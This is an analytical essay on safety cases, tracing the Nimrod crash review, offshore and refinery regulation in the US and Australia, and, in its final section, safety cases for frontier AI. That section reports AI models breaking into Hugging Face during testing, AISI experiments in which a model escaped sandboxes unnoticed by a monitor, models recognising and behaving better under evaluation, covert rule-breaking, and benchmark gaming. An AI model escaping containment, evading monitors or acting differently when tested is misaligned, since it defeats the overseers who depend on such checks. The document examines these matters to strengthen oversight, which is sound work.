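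The Review also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Like the offshore record, that is weak evidence. If the fleet had a 1 in 50 chance each year of a fatal fire like this one, it would still have had about a 55 per cent chance of 30 years without one. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, and at the same rate the chance of 12 years without such a fire would be about 78 per cent. The RAF had also started flying the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s, so the earlier years were a poor guide to the later ones.

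BAE Systems first responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the source of the fuel, but it does not excuse the safety case, because H73 was open wherever the fuel came from. In a statement on the Centre's site, the company accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly and apologised "unreservedly".

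Officials still disagreed about the legal standard the safety case had to meet even after they knew how the aircraft had failed. In May 2008 the coroner said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy, and he recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had reduced the risk to the ALARP level. Haddon-Cave thought this recommendation was based on a misunderstanding of ALARP. In March 2009 the ministry admitted in court papers that XV230 had not been airworthy.

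### Twelve common faults

Haddon-Cave looked at other military safety cases and concluded that the Nimrod's was not unusual. He listed twelve common faults. Among other things, the documents were too long and obscurely worded, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and cost more than the risks justified. Cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological" exercises that collected decades-old design papers and ignored how the equipment had aged.

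Other faults came from how people produced and used the cases. Project teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and maintained it had little say. Many of those who wrote the cases did so only to satisfy the rules, and they tried to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance of the cases, which went unused once they were finished.

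Military officials could have learned about many of these problems from Lord Cullen's report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, published in 2001, five years before XV230 was lost. Witnesses told his inquiry about similar problems with railway safety cases. An assistant chief inspector of railways said that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

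Haddon-Cave was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The diagrams can make gaps in an argument easier to see, but he had seen some that were yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, also warns that the number of boxes on a diagram doesn't measure the argument's quality.

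### From safety case to risk case

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep the method but call the result a "risk case", so that authors would start from the risks rather than from an assumption of safety. He said it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The people who flew and maintained the aircraft should have a major role in writing it, instead of industry writing it for them.

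Haddon-Cave also proposed a new definition. The ministry's standard described a safety case as an argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensive and valid" case that a system is safe. He would have defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". This sets a lower standard of proof, but it directs attention to each risk in turn, and a case with a catastrophic hazard marked open would plainly fail it. However, authors would still be seeking confirmation, a habit Haddon-Cave was trying to break.

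The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations, and the ministry set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed the idea of a risk case but rejected it. The authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* keeps the old name and still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that the system is safe. It also gives the operator the job of managing the risks, whereas Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own each risk case, which would have meant the regulator judging its own document.

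The new regulator was slow to correct the old faults. Its audits found that people across military aviation poorly understood what a good safety case involved. Too many cases were collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim. After commissioning research that reported in October 2016, the regulator accepted that it should be able to endorse a case at key stages of a programme and before an aircraft joins the military register. Endorsement at those stages lets someone outside the project object before the aircraft is flying.

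### Leveson's objection to safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) relies heavily on the Nimrod accident to argue against safety cases. Her main concern is confirmation bias. Even an honest, competent engineer who has to show that fuel can't ignite on a duct will look for insulation, intact seals and years without a fire, while one who has to explain how it could ignite will follow the fuel from an overflowing tank, along the fuselage, to the gap in the insulation.

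In the 2014 *NYTimes* mailing-list exchange, Leveson argued that reviewers have the same problem. A reviewer usually learns about the aircraft from the author's argument, and so sees the hazards the author thought of, in the author's order. She also argued that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each argument on its merits, and she preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. Hobbs (2015) takes a similar view of confirmation bias in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, which reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it.

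In the *NYTimes* exchange, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. A writer in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submitted the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors. The writer saw no difference in how the two groups worked and no sign of systematic bias. This experience is useful, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both groups equally.

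Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE, accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on regulators to challenge safety cases. He thinks Leveson relied too much on Nimrod, which he calls a "seriously flawed safety case model", and paid too little attention to the regulator's role. The Nimrod case supports his view, because no independent regulator challenged it and the adviser who was supposed to challenge it had not read it. But his reply assumes that a regulator's staff can see the system differently from the safety case's author, which Leveson doubts.

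They also disagree about her preferred alternative. Leveson pointed to the American nuclear submarine programme, which relies on prescription. Wilkinson answered that one organisation runs those submarines and they come in only a few classes, whereas dozens of companies run offshore installations that are nearly all different. He added that a rulebook also involves a claim about safety, because it implies that anyone who follows the rules will be safe. By Wilkinson's first argument, the Nimrod seems closer to a submarine than to an oil platform, because it was a single type of aircraft with one operator. A rule that hot ducts must be kept clear of fuel couplings could have applied to the whole fleet.

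### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson also wrote that offshore oil and some other industries that adopted safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. But they agree that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Major accidents are too rare for the British offshore record to settle the question.

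The main study Wilkinson cites is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the British regime had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings suggest that writing a safety case can be useful to the people who do it, as Cullen intended, but the findings are mostly about perceptions.

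Safety-case researchers have become more open about this gap. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, 2021) rejects some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But it counts confirmation bias among the credible criticisms, and it describes the method's supporters as relying on theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. Habli and his colleagues work on safety cases themselves, so their admission carries more weight than the same criticism from an opponent.

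### Writing the counter-argument into the case

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make authors record reasons their claims might be false. Safety engineers call these "defeaters". In a safety case for the Nimrod, the claim might be that fuel cannot ignite on the duct because insulation covers it. A defeater would be that two types of insulation meet at a place where fuel can get between them. The author would then have to answer the defeater, perhaps with an inspection that finds no gap or a redesign that closes one, or leave it in the safety case, unanswered, for the assessor to see.

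Authors may not think of the right defeaters, since they are looking for holes in their own argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies defeaters that arise in practice. Such a list prompts authors and assessors to consider types of doubt they would not have raised unaided, but it can also become another checklist that people fill in without thinking.

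The Nimrod case shows another weakness in this remedy. BAE Systems *had* recorded a doubt about the duct as H73, which its reports marked as open, and three organisations let it pass. Recording defeaters helps only if an unanswered one stops the approval. A rule against accepting any case with an open catastrophic hazard would have delayed the 2004 handover, and applying it would have taken no engineering judgment. The project team might still have avoided the rule by calling the hazard tolerable, as it later did, so someone independent would have had to check the rating.

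Kelly thought organisations too often had people with the skills to build a safety case but not to challenge one. Having a separate person challenge it, with time to read the documents and authority to delay approval, would address this. Haddon-Cave wanted a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room to ask difficult questions. QinetiQ was called the independent adviser at the handover, but it behaved like another member of the team.

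A more adversarial version would have a second team write the strongest argument that the system is *unsafe*. Some writers on frontier AI have suggested reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about Haddon-Cave's proposal, but we cannot tell from the origin of the term whether a second, hostile argument would help. It would at least give the assessor evidence which the safety case's author had no reason to look for.

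### How well reviewers find mistakes

Flawed reasoning seems to be common in real projects' safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies, which followed common patterns. They then developed their taxonomy to help people remove such fallacies before they undermine a system's safety. Typical errors include giving the wrong reasons for a conclusion, drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence and leaving out key evidence. The claim that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years gives the wrong reason for its conclusion. Three cases are too few to show how common fallacies are across whole industries, and an argument with a fallacy can still have a true conclusion.

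Counting the flaws that reviewers find does not show how many they miss. An experimenter could measure this by planting known flaws in a safety case. With a real case, two reviewers working separately can give a rough estimate of the number missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first found, so if that rate holds for all flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither saw. The estimate assumes that each reviewer is as likely to find one flaw as another. If both share the author's blind spots, as Leveson fears, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

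Another approach is to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the whole argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, including Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked claims. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists poor handling of confidence and uncertainty among the main criticisms of safety cases, citing work by Graydon and Holloway. A simple example shows how hard it is to calculate a meaningful number. Suppose a safety claim holds only if ten supporting claims are all true, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each.

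| How the ten claims are related | Confidence that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| They are true or false together | 95% |
| They are independent | 60% |
| At most one of them can be false | 50% |

The assessor's confidence in the individual claims is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of how the claims are related, which the assessor rarely knows. The result also depends on how the author divides the argument. If the author splits each claim in two and the assessor gives 95 per cent to all twenty, the figure for independent claims falls to 36 per cent, although the evidence has not changed. None of these calculations includes a hazard that the author never listed.

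Software might take over some of the reading. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes using programs to look for fallacies, because manual review is laborious and needs expensive experts. A program that reads only the safety case cannot discover an unrecorded gap in an aircraft's insulation. But it could have searched BAE Systems' reports for catastrophic hazards still marked "Open" and found H73.

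## The United States and Australia: who may judge, and what courts demand of the judgment

A British regulator can keep an oil platform closed until the operator persuades it that the platform is safe enough. Gayle McLaughlin, mayor of Richmond, California, and Rafael Moure-Eraso, chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, complained that industrial plants in the United States have "a default right to operate" without even detailing their safety measures (*Op-Eds by Mayor McLaughlin and CSB Chair Rafael Moure-Eraso*, 2014). The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

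If a plant has a default right to operate, the regulator must show that something is wrong before it can intervene. If the operator must first persuade the regulator, the law has to specify what counts as being persuaded and who can challenge the decision. American officials considered requiring operators to do this after two accidents, but decided against it. Australia requires it offshore, and in 2022 its courts overturned a regulator's acceptance of a drilling plan.

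### Deepwater Horizon and the national commission

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission heard evidence about the British and Norwegian regimes. Hopkins reports that the commission recommended a "risk-based performance approach" specific to each facility and similar to the North Sea safety case.

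Some oil executives already liked the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) quotes John Crum of the oil company Apache, who had worked in British waters. He said that an operator there has no excuse when things go wrong, because it wrote the plan. The House of Representatives passed a bill to require a safety case with each drilling lease application, but the bill did not become law.

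William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's, according to OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, doubted that the British regime was so superior. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, cites figures that drilling contractors reported voluntarily to their trade association. These are the totals for 2007 to 2009:

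| | American waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Injuries that cost working time | 108 | 171 |
| All recordable incidents | 651 | 505 |

Per hour worked, deaths were 4.7 times as common in American waters, close to Reilly's figure, but there were only six deaths in all. If the two regions had been equally dangerous, chance alone would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the United States about one time in eight. Injuries that led to lost working time were about 1.7 times as common in European waters, not all of which are British. Neither side could prove much from these numbers, and they are little help in estimating the risk of another blowout.

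Federal regulators adopted parts of the British approach. Paterson notes that the Department of the Interior separated offshore regulation from promoting energy development and collecting revenue, much as Britain had done after Piper Alpha. The regulator also began requiring each operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, describes this regime as mimicking many principles of safety cases, since both hold companies accountable for identifying and minimising major hazards. An American operator must do much of the analysis that a British operator does, but it does not need the regulator to accept a safety argument before it starts work.

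Political resistance to stronger regulation was not new. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* (2013) quotes the commission's finding that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had "either overtly resisted or not supported" efforts to tighten oversight and pay for it. Some opponents of safety cases wanted stricter regulation. The Center for Progressive Reform, whose president was Steinzor, called the commission's endorsement a missed opportunity to set a higher standard in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*.

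### The Chevron refinery at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees, who narrowly escaped serious injury. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment.

California already required refineries to analyse the hazards of their processes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) explains that Chevron did the analysis but failed to identify the kind of corrosion that later burst the pipe. Staff had recommended replacing the whole line with a more resistant material. In 2006 a formal review of the change limited the replacement to a small section, and the part that eventually failed stayed in service. The authorities did not cite Chevron for either decision, because the rules required the company to carry out the analysis and the review but not to make them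 effective. A prescriptive rule could have specified the steel, and a safety case assessor could have sent the analysis back, but California's rules provided for neither.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board can only make recommendations. In a draft report, its staff proposed that California adopt a safety case regime for refineries. The Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* says the inspectors would need technical training and experience "on par" with those of the companies' own staff.

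At a public meeting in Richmond on 15 January 2014, attended by more than 150 people, the Board voted two to one to postpone a decision on the refinery recommendations. Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014) describes the arguments. Mark Griffon, who proposed the delay, wanted staff to answer questions about whether safety cases worked. Beth Rosenberg agreed that the existing system was failing but thought the Board had not had time to investigate the downsides of safety cases. Moure-Eraso wanted to accept the recommendations in full.

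Oil industry representatives said the change would add "complexity and uncertainty" and make refineries less safe. John Bresland, a former chairman of the Board, quoted a letter from Leveson saying there was too little objective evidence that safety cases were superior. A county supervisor and a congressman, George Miller, wanted to strengthen the existing local ordinance instead. Miller pointed out that the refinery was still using clamps on corroded pipes ten months after a deadline for replacing them. He was complaining about enforcement, which a safety case regime would need as much as any other regime.

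Staff of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board then went to Britain to study regulation there, and in November 2014 the Board unanimously approved a final report. *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) calls for many features of the British system without using the term "safety case". Refineries should continuously reduce risk towards a specified target and analyse whether their safeguards work. Technically qualified inspectors should audit refineries more thoroughly, and worker representatives should be able to stop unsafe work. The announcement does not propose requiring refineries to get their safety arguments accepted before operating.

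California had published a draft refinery rule that September. It required companies to review how equipment could corrode or crack, and to reduce risk to "the greatest extent feasible". The final rule took effect in October 2017. It goes well beyond the old one, but refineries still do not need an accepted safety case.

### Could an American regulator do the job?

John Paterson, a legal scholar at the University of Aberdeen, wrote for the same law review symposium on the Gulf disaster as Steinzor. He argued that regulators start with less knowledge than the oil industry and cannot keep up with its technology, so writing complete rules is "an impossible task". He thought it much more straightforward to look for what a company is failing to see. He recommended that the United States borrow selectively from Britain's regime.

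Steinzor thought American regulators had too few people even for that. The offshore regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, and she predicted that Congress would not pay for many more. In 1992, HSE had about twice as many inspectors for a few hundred installations. Bresland raised the same problem at Richmond, saying that the Board's staff underestimated the resources a new regime would need. As Hopkins warned, inspectors with enough expertise also cost more. Paterson made the job sound easier than it is, since even HSE's specialists let Shell's Penguins vessel start production with an unsuitable design.

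Steinzor also disliked leaving the calculations to industry. American agencies generally do their own risk analysis and use it to write a rule for a whole industry. They have to disclose the studies they rely on, and the companies and their critics can dispute the reasoning. In Britain the operator does the analysis, and outsiders never see the result. She asked why BP, with its long experience in the North Sea, had failed so badly in the Gulf if safety cases changed how companies think. That is a fair challenge to the more ambitious claims about safety culture. But BP's Gulf well was under American rules, so we can't infer from the accident what BP would have done if a regulator had been able to refuse its case.

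Steinzor had stronger evidence from HSE's KP3 inspections, where ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of occupied areas failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. Paterson also took the KP3 findings seriously, but thought they showed that HSE had to watch how companies balanced safety against cost. He asked what would replace the safety case. Steinzor's answer was to require the best available "failsafe" technology, publish the compliance documents and impose strong civil and criminal liability.

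Paterson thought the European Union might turn against the British approach after the Gulf disaster, but the EU's 2013 directive followed it. Later evidence has supported Steinzor's suspicion that safety cases were too abstract to help workers. She cited a consultant's estimate of 390 to 610 pages for a medium-sized platform. In 2018, Thompson and Taylor, who worked for the same consultancy, described safety cases of 800 pages or more and asked whether details of windows and lavatories belonged in them.

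### Risk, proof and secrecy in American law

Steinzor argued that British safety cases conflict with American law because they tolerate too much risk. By her account, they allow workers to face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year and limit spending to £1 million (then about $1.6 million) per life saved. The Environmental Protection Agency had recently valued a life at $8.8 million. But operators must still satisfy the ALARP test when the risk is below the 1 in 1,000 limit, and multiplying the £1 million by HSE's minimum factor of six gives about $9.5 million at her exchange rate.

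Her discussion of the Supreme Court's 1980 *Benzene* decision points to a more serious obstacle. The federal workplace regulator had limited benzene in air to one part per million. The Court sent the rule back because the agency had not proved that workers faced a "significant risk" without the limit. It suggested that a reasonable person might consider a risk significant if regular exposure carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death in total, rather than per year. By comparison, a worker who faced the British upper limit every year for 45 years would have about a 4.4 per cent chance of being killed.

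The agency lowered the benzene limit seven years later, after an international body estimated 170 extra cases of leukaemia per 1,000 heavily exposed workers. Until then, uncertainty about the danger had favoured industry, whereas under ALARP it should count against the operator.

The Court was interpreting a statute, so Congress could put the burden on operators in a particular industry. Richmond Confidential reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA already used the safety case approach. American law does not rule out the approach, but a regulator would need clear authority from Congress to withhold permission merely because an operator had not persuaded it.

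Steinzor's other legal objection was to secrecy. In Britain only managers, consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, worker representatives could see a full offshore safety case. American air and water pollution permits are public, and she wanted auditors, insurers and campaigners to be able to check what oil companies had promised. Her objection is a good reason not to copy British practice exactly, but a safety case need not be secret. Congress could require operators to publish theirs, with sensitive details removed.

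### NOPSEMA and the Tiwi Islands

The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) regulates Australia's offshore industry. In 2022 a court reviewed NOPSEMA's acceptance of an environment plan, which explains how a company will manage the effects of its activity on nature, people and communities. An environment plan is a different document from a safety case.

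Under the regulations then in force, NOPSEMA had to accept a plan if it was "reasonably satisfied" that the plan met a list of criteria. For example, the plan had to suit the nature and scale of the activity and show that environmental risks would be acceptable and as low as reasonably practicable. It also had to show that the company had consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the work might affect.

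Santos, an Australian energy company, wanted to drill up to eight gas wells about 138 kilometres north of the Tiwi Islands. NOPSEMA twice asked for more information before accepting the third version of the plan in March 2022. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the islands' Munupi clan, went to court because Santos had not consulted his clan about waters to which it has long-standing spiritual and cultural ties. In September a judge set the acceptance aside, a setback for the $3.6 billion project (Paul, 2022, *Australia Court Scraps Drilling Permit for Santos' $3.6B Barossa Offshore Gas Project*).

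Santos appealed, and the parties disagreed about how closely a court should examine the regulator's satisfaction. Santos' *Appellant's outline of submissions in reply* (2022) argues that "reasonably satisfied" meant no more than the ordinary legal requirement not to be unreasonable. It says Tipakalippa sought a higher standard that would let judges decide for themselves whether the facts were enough to satisfy the regulator.

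In *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022), the appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with Santos on this point. They held that the regulator's satisfaction needed an "evident and intelligible justification" and that the regulator had to form that view "reasonably, rationally, and on a correct understanding of the law". AUSPUBLAW's *Reasonable satisfaction of consultation* (2023) calls such satisfaction a "subjective jurisdictional fact". This is a fact about what the regulator believed, and the regulator has no legal power to accept the plan without that belief.

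Santos still lost. It had argued that "interests" meant legal interests, so it had to consult people with fishing licences but not people whose connection to the sea was spiritual or cultural. The judges found nothing in the regulations to support that limit. In its plan, Santos had described the islanders' ties to the sea and said that an oil spill could harm the marine life they relied on. NOPSEMA's official had made the same mistake as Santos about who counted, and so could not lawfully have been satisfied that the company had consulted everyone it had to. The judges did not need to decide whether the drilling was environmentally acceptable.

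Much of this reasoning would apply to a safety case if the law made acceptance depend on the regulator's satisfaction. A court could ask whether the assessor had understood the legal test and had an intelligible reason for thinking the case met it. But judges are more used to interpreting a word like "interests" than to deciding whether a computer model predicts explosions well enough, and a court would probably leave the technical question to an assessor who had considered the evidence and given reasons. The duty to consult everyone affected is specific to environment plans, so a safety case would not fail on that ground.

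The regulator also needs good records. The court could judge the decision only on the material in front of NOPSEMA's official. NOPSEMA listed that material in an affidavit that did not name the official, and had left two documents out of the original bundle. The judges accepted the list but called the reliance on the affidavit "less than satisfactory". An assessor who relies on experience without writing down how it applied to the case would give a court even less to examine.

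### Refusing a case and accepting one

NOPSEMA could withhold acceptance if it was unpersuaded on any one of the criteria, without having to prove that the plan was dangerous. It then had to tell the company which criterion the plan had failed and allow a reasonable time to revise it. If the new version still fell short, NOPSEMA could refuse it, ask for another revision, accept part of it, or attach conditions.

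Suppose a law required a regulator to be satisfied that a platform is safe, without listing any criteria. The operator would still have to persuade the regulator, but it could more easily claim that a refusal was arbitrary. It might show that the regulator had accepted the same explosion model from a competitor a year earlier. If the regulator wrote only that its officials "remain unconvinced", a court would have no justification to review. The refusal would be much easier to defend if the regulator explained that nobody had tested the model in a room this large, and why its specialists expected the model to underestimate the blast. Even if the operator's own experts disagreed, the court would ask whether the judgment was rational and lawful, not whether it was right. American courts can also set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", so an American regulator would need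 to give the same kind of reasons.

An acceptance is harder to challenge than a refusal, because the operator has no reason to complain. Someone else has to know what is in the document, have a legal right to sue and find an error that a court will recognise. Tipakalippa could do all this, and the regulations required NOPSEMA to publish environment plans on its website. If a safety case were confidential, the operator could still contest a refusal, but outsiders would seldom know enough to contest an acceptance. A regulator that wanted to stay out of court would then have a reason to accept doubtful cases.

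## Safety cases for frontier AI and the dispute over evidence of alignment

When NOPSEMA refused a drilling plan, it had to name the criterion the plan had failed. Developers have begun working towards safety cases for frontier AI models, but anyone assessing one would struggle to name such a criterion, because researchers disagree about what counts as evidence that a model is aligned.

### From research proposal to company guidelines

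Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main types of safety case argument in March 2024. That October, Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published sketches, which outline a safety case but leave out most of the evidence. They argued in one sketch that a model was too weak to help with cyberattacks, and in another that safeguards would contain a model that tried to do harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

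The idea became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models acted autonomously during safety testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and began rewriting its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

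On 28 September OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

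卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of staff must look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently, and write a "dissent report" that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

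These rules would have helped with the Nimrod, where three organisations let an open hazard pass. Under the rules, an unanswered alert stops the work, and the dissenter has the job that Haddon-Cave wanted for his "Mr Awkward". However, OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, a position similar to that of the Ministry of Defence when it approved a safety case it had commissioned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI labs would agree on the limits and could loosen them as safety methods improve. As in a safety case regime, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.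 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

### What a developer can argue

A developer can argue in three main ways that a model will not cause a catastrophe: the model is too weak to do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model is aligned and would not try. Clymer and colleagues also described a fourth, in which people defer to a trusted AI adviser that vouches for the model. But someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, which raises the same problem.

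The argument from weakness is the easiest to check. Testers give the model tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and help it as much as a real attacker could. If it still fails, its intentions hardly matter. But the argument holds only until a model succeeds. By August 2026 OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A developer can also rely on the argument after it has stopped being true. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had left the model involved unmonitored because the company was mistaken about the model's abilities.

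When a model is no longer too weak to be dangerous, its developer can turn to safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. It tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, then adds protections against misuse and misalignment once customers have access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also required classifiers to run on the internal activity of its most capable models during reinforcement learning. According to Constantin, the classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add about 20 per cent to the computing cost.

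This argument resembles the one for the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B, since neither requires anyone to trust the main system. But models seem to be getting better at evading monitors, whereas a reactor fault does not get better at getting past the backup. AISI tested whether models that had been told to leave a simulated sandbox could do so without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in the weakest sandbox in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

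AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to take part in 64 per cent of all runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, then out of every 100 runs there it refused 64, tried but failed or was caught in about 20, and escaped unnoticed in about 16. Had it tried in the 64 refused runs with the same success rate, it would have escaped unnoticed in about 29 of them. On these figures, the model's refusals prevented more escapes than the sandbox and monitor, which stopped about 20. As models get better at escaping, a safety case has to rely more on their unwillingness to try, which is the argument from alignment.

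A 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and AISI colleagues shows what an argument from alignment might involve. The developer trains a model through debate, in which copies of it criticise each other's answers before a judge. The safety case needs four claims: the model has become good at debating, a good debater must be mostly honest, the model will stay honest in use, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. The third claim is the hardest to support, because it concerns how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. The fourth follows the reasoning used at Sizewell B, where the inspectorate limited how much depended on the software.

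### Behaviour in tests

The most direct evidence of alignment is how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to lie, cheat or disobey. Researchers can set up thousands of such situations and count the failures. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the model o3 to reason about rules against secretly breaking instructions. After the training, o3 secretly broke rules in 0.4 per cent of test runs, down from 13 per cent.

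It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to real use. After training, the models more often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured models' ability to tell when they are being tested, known as "evaluation awareness", by showing models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

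In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test reported by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't mean it believed it was being tested each time, or that it would have behaved worse if it hadn't considered the possibility. But even if it behaved well in those runs, an assessor can't tell from them how it would have behaved otherwise.

A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption, familiar from Sizewell B, that tests are a random sample of real demands. Software that fails 1 time in 1,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,600 tests. If a model misbehaves in 1 real task in 1,000, but recognises 19 tests out of 20 and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 1 test in 20,000 and have about a 79 per cent chance of passing all 4,600. Testers could compensate by running twenty times as many tests if they knew the recognition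 rate, but they don't. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

More realistic tests should help, but testers would need a way to tell when the tests were realistic enough. Axios reports that testers are also short of time and computing power. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the systems for evaluating those same models, which could give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage.

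Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for the research organisation METR, raises another doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. This could happen even if a model never thinks about being tested, because training may reward whatever behaviour scores well.

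### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a harmful plan that the model's actions do not yet show. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended investing in monitoring chains of thought, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it might be fragile.

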